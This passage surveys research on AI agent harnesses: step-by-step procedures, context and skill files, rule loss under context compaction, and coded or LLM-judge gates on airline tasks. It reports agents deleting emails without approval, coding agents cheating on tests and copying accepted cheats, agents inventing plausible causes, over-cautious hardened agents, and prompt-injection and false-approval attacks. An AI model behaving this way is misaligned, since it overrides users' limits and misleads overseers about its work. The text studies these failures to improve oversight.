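*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach between advisory rules and a full program. Its agent designs and analyses structures such as steel frames and trusses. The language model chooses which tool to call next, but each tool accepts only certain inputs. For example, an analysis must use the recorded model of the structure, not figures from the conversation.

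The experiment tested nine models on 50 tasks, three times each. In the generic condition, the agent had only general guidance on structures. In the full condition, it could also use specialist instructions for each type of structure, with matching checks. A run succeeded only if the structure matched the reference, the analysis gave the right numbers and the agent met every other requirement.

| Model | Generic | Full workflow | Full workflow, all three runs |
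|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 36.7% | 97.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0% | 88.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 86.7% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.3% | 50.0% | 18% |
| All nine models | 22.0% | 82.9% | 67.3% |

All nine models improved, by 41 to 85 points. The generic agents built a structural model in 87% of their runs, but only 25% of all their runs produced one that matched the reference. Most of the other runs failed silently, with output that looked like a result.

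Qin and colleagues warn that the two conditions differ in several ways, including the instructions, the choice of workflow and the checks. They also put the same specialist tools and instructions into OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness. There, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 96.7% of runs, almost the same as in StructureClaw, although OpenClaw took nearly twice as long. The improvement in success rate therefore came mostly from the specialist tools and instructions, not from how StructureClaw runs the loop.

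### When a strict procedure gets in the way

The main objection to enforced order is that a procedure can be wrong or incomplete, and an agent that sees only one step at a time can't correct it. *One Step at a Time* contains evidence for this. Averaged over the four models, step-by-step delivery changed grounded success by very different amounts in different domains:

| Domain | Change in grounded success |
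|---|---|
| Detecting faked web traffic | +39.8 points |
| Patient intake | +13.3 points |
| Verifying business customers | +7.6 points |
| Customer service | −3.4 points |
| Referral abuse, complex version | −14.0 points |
| Video classification | −21.6 points |

The large gains came where agents had been skipping the procedure. For example, Ministral's grounded success on faked web traffic rose from 6% to 64%. Agents did much worse on procedures with many branches, where a later choice determines what the agent should look for early on. If an airline's agent has to record the customer's reason for cancelling before it sees that insurance covers only cancellations for health or weather, it may write down "family emergency" without asking whether anyone was ill.

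SOP-Bench has two versions of the referral abuse procedure, which allow a rough test of this explanation. Step-by-step delivery lowered performance by about 6 points on the simple version, which has three tools and three possible outcomes, and by 14 points on the complex one, which has six tools and seven outcomes. The versions also differ in other ways, such as how much account history the agent has to consider. *SOP-Maze* separates procedures with many options at a single point from those with long chains of conditions, and these two forms of branching may need different remedies. Schabert and Peters suggest letting the server pick the next step based on the tool results, but they haven't tested this.

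Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) go further in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, arguing that strong models no longer need enforced order for conversations that follow a procedure. They compared giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole procedure in its prompt with using LangGraph, a popular framework, to show it only the instructions for the current step. Each version handled 200 simulated conversations per domain, and a language model graded them.

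| Domain | Failures, whole procedure in the prompt | Failures, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Technical support | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 5.0% | 17.0% |

The step-by-step version sometimes repeated questions or ended the conversation before the customer had what she needed. In insurance, one mistake at the start could lead to the wrong questions and then the wrong decision on coverage. A model from another company graded the same conversations and also rated the whole procedure higher on task success, accuracy and consistency.

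This is good evidence against one way of enforcing order, but not against all of them. LangGraph kept the steps in strict order but asked a model to choose the path at each branch. A program that chose branches by reading the booking record would not make those errors. The agents also had no tools, so the experiment couldn't detect skipped checks, the problem that step-by-step delivery reduced most in SOP-Bench. Dennis and colleagues say that enforced order may still help smaller models and agents that use tools.

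Mistakes in the procedure itself are a separate problem. In pilot runs of SOP-Bench's customer service tasks, agents given the procedure step by step scored 14 points lower than agents given all the rules in the prompt. The records showed that the procedure checked whether a case needed escalating before checking whether it was already resolved, so the agent escalated resolved cases. Models that could see all the rules had largely worked around this mistake. Another agent used the records to correct the order in less than a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points.

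A faulty tool caused a similar problem in a domain that Schabert and Peters excluded. The tool for checking a package's barcode based its answer on whether the order number was even, and it was wrong in 41% of cases. Agents that followed the procedure got 45% of tasks right. Agents with all the rules in the prompt got 57%, because they ignored the tool and read the answer from the task data. This shortcut also hid the fault, which was visible only in the step-by-step records.

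Enforcement therefore makes errors in a procedure more harmful but easier to find. If the airline's program treats an upgraded ticket as a business ticket, it will refund every customer who tries the upgrade trick, whereas an agent might refund only some. But the refunds will all have the same cause, so one correction will stop them. Writing the program can also expose such errors before it is used. Of 53 workflows that Qiu and colleagues tracked, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of work between a person and an agent. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which their owners had to resolve first.

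A strict procedure does less damage if it can stop when a case doesn't fit. Kumar and colleagues had a model write workflow code from recorded runs and allowed the code to return no answer, which sent the task back to the model. They kept code for an individual step only if it rarely gave wrong answers on cases that hadn't been used to write it. Alibaba's program for sorting app crashes passes a case to a person if it can't match the crash to a file in the source code. Previously, an agent would invent a plausible cause for such a crash. With this rule and a similar one for finding the responsible code change, the share of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%.

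## Experiments on the context an agent is given

An agent's context includes more than the procedure in its prompt. Experiments that vary the context while keeping the model fixed have found large effects in some cases and none in others. Extra text helps mainly when it gives the agent something it needs and can't find elsewhere.

### How a harness assembles context

Bousetouane uses the term "context assembly" for choosing what the model reads, how to arrange it and which sources to trust. Before every call to the model, the harness combines the fixed instructions and tool descriptions with the conversation so far, and may add documents or stored notes that seem relevant. If the total approaches the limit of what the model can read, the harness drops or summarises older material.

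Any of these steps can mislead the airline's agent:

- **Missing evidence:** the search doesn't return the insurance record, so the agent relies on the customer's word.
- **Conflicting instructions:** the policy forbids a refund, but a service guide tells the agent to satisfy every customer in one conversation.
- **Unclear tool descriptions:** two tools have nearly the same name, and neither description mentions that one of them also issues a refund.
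- **Stale memory:** a stored note records a gold membership that has since lapsed.
- **Too much text:** the right clause is in the context, but in the middle of a long document, where models tend to make less use of it.

Poor tool descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. It reports a 73% rate of repeated tool names and thousands of descriptions that misstate a tool's inputs or omit what it returns. In a controlled test that altered the descriptions, the explanation of what a tool does had the largest effect on which tool the model chose (11.6%), followed by the description's accuracy (8.8%).

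### Three grades of context

Bousetouane tested whole contexts instead of single faults. The agents used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, and each kept the same model while its context changed. The poor context gave a vague role, little guidance on tools and few reference documents. The structured context gave a clear role, precise tool descriptions and a body of reference documents. The hardened context added written rules on when to refuse, escalate or ask for confirmation, and separated trusted instructions from outside text. The study ran 300 evaluations of 25 turns each, and panels of language models scored the results from 0 to 10.

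| Average per evaluation | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Hallucination resistance | 3.21 | 5.61 | 5.40 |
| Tool use | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Critical failures | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Quality of the context | 4.37 | 8.08 | 8.68 |

Adding structure cut critical failures by two-thirds and used only about 10% more tokens. Adding written safety rules then made behaviour slightly worse on every measure, although the judges rated the context itself more highly. Bousetouane suggests the rules made agents too cautious, which could explain why they finished less work but not why they also became slightly less safe.

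The decline may be due to chance, since the paper includes no significance tests. The three failure figures also equal 37, 12 and 14 divided by nine, which would be unlikely if each were an average over about 100 evaluations. If they come from nine evaluations per grade, the hardened agents had only two more critical failures in total than the structured ones.

The judges also scored each context on seven features, and Bousetouane compared these scores with the agents' behaviour. The strongest correlation, 0.63, was between grounding (how well the context supplies evidence for the agent's claims) and hallucination resistance. Guardrail coverage correlated with safety at 0.44. But the poor contexts scored worse on every feature, and the agents given them behaved worse in every way, so almost any feature would correlate with almost any behaviour. Correlations for unmatched pairs, such as role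 clarity and hallucination resistance, could rule this out, but the paper doesn't give them. The hardened contexts scored higher than the structured ones on guardrail coverage (8.7 against 7.0), yet the agents given them were less safe.

Language models judged both the contexts and the behaviour. Bousetouane kept the context score out of the behaviour score, but a judge biased towards tidy, well-documented agents could still raise both. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the evaluation tool. In a separate test, an agent wrote a policy manual, and the agent's score for hallucination resistance rose from 2 to 10 as its context improved. But a different detector in the same tool found no unsupported claims at any context grade, so at least one of the two measures was wrong or was measuring something else.

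The large gain from structure is plausible because the poor context lacked information the agents needed. But the documents, the tool descriptions and the clarity of the role all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and explains how to test and change its code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had committed instruction files.

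Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Most generated files included a project overview, but it didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Agents can usually work out a project's layout by looking through the project themselves.

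Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. With the instruction file always in context, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53% to 56% and Codex's fell from 59% to 57%. With so small a sample, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points. Khatri also examined the near misses, which are more informative. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. The instruction file contained no fact that would have prevented this mistake.

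One line in a file, a warning that a project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, may have saved time. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

Both studies used Python projects, where the model was already trained on the language and can read the code. But in τ-bench, the agent can't work out the airline's refund policy from the booking database, which is probably why removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt hurt its performance so much.

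### Skill documents

A skill is a folder containing a written procedure for one type of task, and sometimes scripts and reference files, which an agent loads as needed. Skills helped much more in one benchmark than in another. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested curated skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, and the average success rate across 18 pairs of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work in 3,920 paired runs, and the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

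Part of the difference comes from the subject. In *SkillsBench*, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more. The choice of tasks also matters. *SkillsBench* reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark's average overstates the benefit of a typical skill. Han and colleagues had a model write tasks to suit each of 98 public skills. This should have favored the skills, yet 92 had no detectable effect.

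Of the other six, four helped and two hurt. At the 5% significance level, up to about five of 98 skills would pass the test by chance even if none had any effect, so these counts are weak evidence. The records of the runs show more clearly what a skill can do:

- One skill raised the share of checks passed from 60% to 77%. Without it, half of the runs wrote their own code for loading settings and never added the library that the task expected.
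- Another lowered the share by 17 points. In the harmful runs, agents copied a skill's templates even where these contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

In the second case, the instructions conflicted, and the agent followed the more concrete text. An airline could cause the same problem by giving its agent a sample conversation that ends in a refund its policy forbids.

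The same skill can help one agent and hurt another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the *SkillsBench* tasks with three models in three harnesses. The skills raised average success in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 of the 87 tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be chance, because each condition had only three runs. A clearer case is an exam-scheduling task for which the skills recommended a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek solved the task in all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 solved it every time with the skills, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when the recommended one failed.

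In *SkillsBench*, the longest skill documents helped least. Compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length ones 21.5, detailed ones 14.5 and comprehensive ones 0.7. Skills of different lengths belonged to different tasks, so length may not be the cause. Agents that had to write their own skills before starting the task scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills, partly because the writing took effort away from the task and partly because some of the advice was wrong.

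It is hard to tell whether a skill is good by reading it. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) found that over 99% of skill files violated at least one recommended writing practice, so a check for such faults would reject nearly everything. Relevance isn't a reliable guide either. Cheng and colleagues had a model rank public skills by relevance to each task, and in 16 of 69 comparisons a lower-ranked skill outperformed the top-ranked one. Ranking skills by whether they covered the operations a task required raised success by 4 to 6 percentage points, which was only three or four more successes in 69 runs. Running the agent on the actual task with and without the skill is a better test.

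### Rules that disappear from the context

The guardrails in Bousetouane's hardened context were written rules that nothing outside the model enforced, so they could work only while they remained in the context. On long tasks they may not remain there, because harnesses make room by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction).

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before the conversation was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary included the rule to wait for approval in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule after compaction reduced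 the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

*Governance Decay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. No model broke the rule when it was in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the violation rate was 30% overall, 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when it had kept it. To rule out other effects of summarising, *Governance Decay* also tested one model, GLM, on edited summaries. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

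In broader tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. In one group of tests, summaries kept about 90% of the constraints from 10,000-token conversations, and the share fell as conversations grew towards 100,000 tokens. Copying the constraints into a separate list and attaching it to every summary kept over 90% of them. A gate outside the model avoids the problem altogether for rules that a program can check, because its rules are never part of the conversation.

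An operator who watches only task success may not notice when compaction drops an agent's rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long research and programming tasks and varied how soon compaction began. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read a million tokens, scored about the same whenever it began. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller limit, scored 0.38 on one benchmark with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. On two programming tasks, however, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules against cheating, and by the tenth summary about two were gone.

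Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Similarly, an agent can look up the airline's booking record again, but it can't look up a customer's request to change nothing without her approval if a summary drops it.

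*Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (Gaggar, 2026) reports that protecting identifiers, permissions and unfinished work from trimming raises task success from 67% to as much as 96%. These figures are weak evidence because the paper doesn't name its models or give the number of tasks. The protective method was also built with annotations of which information mattered, and the competing methods didn't have them.

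### Rules that lose to an example

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context because of something else in that context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this by giving coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

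Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Further experiments varied what the agent saw:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
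| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The first row suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, since those agents had seen no cheat. But an example also shows agents how to cheat, which may be why many copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. A guardrail that rejects bad work but leaves it in the shared context therefore prevents only part of the harm.

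The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if the record showed that it had been.

The effect depended heavily on what stayed in the context. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted cheater was enough to raise cheating from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

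Models differed greatly: an accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't pass, so the rates may be much lower in other work. An airline whose agent reads past cases would still have reason to keep wrongly approved refunds out of them. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but doesn't settle whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

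## Experiments on guardrails that check actions

Unlike a rule in the prompt, which works only if the model follows it, a gate can block a forbidden call that the model proposes. In experiments, gates have prevented most of the violations their rules cover, and some have prevented all of them. Their effect on task success varies much more. Some gates raised success by more than 10 points, while others stopped agents from finishing most of the ordinary tasks they could otherwise complete.

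### One cancellation at the gate

Suppose the customer with the uninsured economy ticket tells the airline's agent that she booked it this morning, and the agent believes her. With a gate in front of the cancellation tool, the exchange continues like this:

1. The agent proposes to cancel her reservation, and the harness passes the call to the gate before the tool runs.
2. The gate looks up the reservation in the airline's database. It finds an uninsured economy ticket, booked three days ago, for a flight that the airline hasn't cancelled.
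3. The gate applies the cancellation rule to these facts and denies the call. If the rule had allowed the cancellation, the tool would have run as usual.
4. In place of a tool result, the agent receives the reason, which is that the policy doesn't allow cancelling such a ticket more than 24 hours after booking.
5. The agent plans again with this reason in its context. It should now refuse or offer something that the policy permits.
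6. If the agent keeps proposing forbidden calls, the harness hands the case to a member of staff.

Reddy and colleagues built such a gate for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to try to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while each version without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

The gate works here because it takes the booking time from the database. Yu and colleagues' gate uses only tool results and the customer's messages, not the agent's statements. A customer's message can show that she agreed to a change, but not that she is insured. Each confirmation covers one attempt, so if a change fails, the agent has to ask again, because its next attempt may differ from what the customer approved.

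The last step matters because some agents don't recover by themselves. In another of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent two retries before its guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

### When the gate lacks a fact

When the database is down or a gate's own code crashes, a gate that fails open lets the call through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, while the gate in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) fails closed. It stopped 1,702 calls in customer-service tasks. It stopped 72 of these because of faults in the surrounding software, mostly in how it handled prices, and not because it had established that the call broke a rule.

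The wording of a rule can also determine, without anyone noticing, what happens when information is missing. Suppose the airline writes "block the cancellation if the ticket is economy and uninsured". If the insurance field is missing, the condition isn't met and the cancellation goes through. If the airline writes "allow the cancellation only if the ticket is insured or meets another listed condition", the missing field blocks it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

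One of their own rules failed open in this way. In tests on a workplace chat system, it checked a field that the tool it guarded didn't have, so it never fired, and 15 of 105 attacks led to a harmful call. A broader rule that checked every destination field stopped all of these calls, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57% to 14%.

### Four gates on the airline tasks

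Reddy and colleagues tested four coded gates, which checked whether a ticket qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the allowance, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. Each agent attempted all 50 airline tasks, and in the first experiment it attempted each task five times.

| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
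|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, new random seeds, 15 attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

A gate can raise success by blocking forbidden cancellations, which leave the database in the wrong state and usually make the task fail. 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent, so without a gate nothing prompted it to try something else. The gates also made it more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

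The result for GPT-4o mini is fairly solid, though the second experiment used new seeds on the same tasks. The result for GPT-5.2 is weaker because nobody has repeated it and the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

The overall change depends on how often gates fire and on what happens when they do:

overall change = (share of tasks where a gate fires × change on those tasks) + (share where none fires × change on those tasks).

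For GPT-4o mini, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on these rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.

A gate can't change a run in which it never fires, so the 2.4 points are probably chance, and the gates themselves added about 10. For GPT-5.2, gates fired on 18 tasks:

0.36 × 33.3 + 0.64 × (−2.5) = 12.0 − 1.6 = 10.4.

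The formula also shows why the result may not hold for another business. If only 5% of an airline's requests were likely to lead the agent to break a rule, a gain of 19.2 points on those requests would add about one point overall. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues got a gain of 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they were likely to cause this kind of mistake.

They also checked each blocked call against the task's reference solution and counted the block as correct if the solution didn't contain that call. This audit included a fifth gate, on changes to basic economy tickets.

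| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate blocked 40 permitted changes and only two forbidden ones. It was as deterministic as the other gates, but code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong.

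Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The last column supports this only weakly, because removing that gate lowered the score by 2 points, while the four gates together had raised it by 12.4. Removing the passenger gate appeared to raise the score, even though that gate made no mistakes. Differences this small may be due to chance, so the counts of correct blocks are better evidence than the effects of removing gates.

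### Showing, telling and enforcing

An agent might do just as well if software gave it the facts and left the decision to the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this with procurement projects. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some of them, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. The results are for Qwen3-235B when it didn't reason before each reply.

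| What the agent had | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction and a gate | 98% |

In one project, the agent ordered an insurance certificate again even though it could see on the checklist that it had already obtained one. When the model reasoned before each reply, the difference between the last two conditions was no longer statistically significant.

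The 98% score reflects the gate more than the agent. A simple program that tried to carry out every request, with no memory of what it had done, scored 99% behind the same gate. An operator who tests an agent only behind a gate could therefore miss how poorly the agent follows the rules until a case comes up that the gate doesn't cover.

### Permits, requirements and prohibitions

LeanGuard is a more general gate, with three kinds of rules:

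- A permit opens up a type of action, such as cancelling reservations. The gate denies any call that no permit covers.
- A requirement adds a condition, such as that the reservation belongs to this customer, that the ticket qualifies for cancellation, or that the customer has confirmed.
- A prohibition rules out an action whatever else is true, such as erasing an audit log.

The gate allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check raises an error. A broad permit therefore can't override an unmet requirement.

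Some rules depend on earlier events, so the gate keeps a journal, which rules can refer to in three ways. "Once" means something has happened at some point, for example that the agent has looked up this reservation. "Previous" refers to the last relevant event. "Since" means a condition has held continuously from some event onwards, for example that the booking has stayed the same since the customer confirmed. A rule can limit each of these to a period of time, or to events about one customer or reservation.

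The gate also records each call in the journal before the tool runs. If a refund times out, the agent can't simply send it again, because the first one may have gone through.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the gate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that, for every set of rules and every history, any call the gate allows satisfies the rules as written. The computer checks this proof once, when the operator builds the policy, so checking doesn't slow down individual calls.

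Like the theorems on exact gates, the proof takes for granted that the written rules match the policy, that the gate's facts are true and that every consequential call passes through it. A language model drafted LeanGuard's rules from the policy text and people corrected them by hand, so mistakes may remain. The proof also leaves two other things open:

- **The customer may not have agreed.** In the experiments, a separate model call turned the conversation into a record of consent, and it sometimes got this wrong. One recorded approval, for example, left out the customer's limit on what she would pay.
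- **The harm may be in the reply.** Among attacks that aimed only at what the agent wrote to the customer, 30% still succeeded with the gate, compared with 41% without it.

### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. When a guardrail denied a tool call, agents in one condition learned only that the call hadn't run. In another condition, they also learned which rule it broke and got a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

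| | No gate | Gate, bare denial | Gate, denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | n/a | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the gate never runs a call that its rules deny. The 33 is a minimum because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check from the records whether customers had consented. But these calls occurred in only 28 of 1,390 ungated runs, so the gate had few chances to prevent a task from failing by blocking them. The drop in success was statistically significant when the gate gave a bare denial, but the remaining drop of 1.8 points when it added feedback could be due to chance.

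The gate had a much larger effect on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Sankar and colleagues allowed the agent there to read the customer's records but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks made through the user's own request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks made through planted text fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

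That fall is due more to the permissions than to the gate's accuracy. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. With the gate, the agent failed 1,918 ordinary cases that it had solved without it. The gate refused to register a patient in 992 of these, and in another 810 the first obstacle was an unauthorised change. An airline would get a similar result if its agent could read bookings but not cancel them.

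### Feedback after a denial

The last two rows of the table above show the effect of feedback. Agents repeated the same forbidden call 30% of the time after a bare denial and 22% of the time when they were told the reason. Agents that were told the reason also found a permitted way to carry out more of the denied actions, for example by asking for the missing confirmation first. Most denied actions still never happened, often because the policy didn't allow them under any circumstances.

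Feedback raised success by 2.0 points overall compared with a bare denial, and four of the five models improved, but the overall difference could be chance. The 27-billion-parameter model did worse with feedback. It failed 43 tasks with feedback that it solved with bare denials, but in 35 of those failures it never received a denial, so the feedback can't have caused them.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change that would make a denied call permitted. Lean found a provably permitted version of 88 of the 252 calls denied because of a wrong value, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on success is unknown. A corrected call may also differ from what the customer wants. In 18 cases, the correction would have charged a flight change to a card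 instead of a travel certificate, but a customer might prefer to keep her old flight.

None of the tests of coded gates on the airline tasks distinguishes as clearly between the benefit of blocking an action and the benefit of explaining why it was blocked. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the explanations their gates returned.

### Coded rules compared with LLM judges

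*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared the two kinds of gate on the same airline tasks. ToolGuard, the coded gate, consists of Python checks generated from the policy. It can look up records but can't read the conversation. PolicyGuard has a language model read the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation before each change, and explain what is missing if it blocks the call. This model was always the same as the agent's.

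| Agent | No gate | Coded gate | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The figures are the share of tasks solved on all four attempts. The coded gate lowered Claude's score because it blocked permitted actions. Of the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, Claude reliably solved 13 without a gate, 5 with the coded gate and 15 with the judge. The judge's gains for individual models are uncertain, but the gain across all three models is statistically significant.

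This comparison is weaker evidence for judges than it seems, because the judge also had more information. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or on earlier tool results, for example on whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. When they withheld the conversation from a simpler version of the judge, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change. Coded gates that record confirmations, such as those of Yu and colleagues and of Sankar and colleagues, can also enforce some of these requirements.

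A separate judge helped more than having the agent review its own work. GPT-5.4 reliably solved 58% of tasks with the judge, but 50% when it reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist.

Model judges make mistakes that coded checkers don't. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess 160 changes that their coded checker had already classified, and the two disagreed on 77 of them. In 30 of these cases, the booking and order records showed that the judge had a fact wrong. For example, it ruled that four tickets booked 23 hours earlier were too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. In three cases, the coded checker had missed a violation. Another 43 disagreements were about what counts as a customer's confirmation, and one remained unresolved. The sample contained an unusually high share of violations, so these numbers aren't error rates for everyday calls.

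Judges are also slower than coded checks and easier to mislead. In Yu and colleagues' reconstruction of PolicyGuard, the judge lengthened runs by 74%, whereas their coded gate decided in microseconds. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an agent with a judge refused all 24 forbidden requests on all four attempts. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, that number fell to 21, which was still better than the 18 without a judge.

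The two kinds of gate therefore suit different rules. The airline can use code to check the 24-hour limit and a judge to decide whether the customer agreed to the change after seeing the price.

### Three checks for ordinary mistakes

Naik and colleagues used a judge for mistakes in general, not for breaches of a policy. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, some with faulty tools or planted instructions. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran three checks at once:

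- whether the arguments were complete and made sense
- whether the agent had skipped a tool it needed
- whether the call was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one

The checks raised the scores of all six models tested, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the prompt were less effective for every model, and they lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.3 points.

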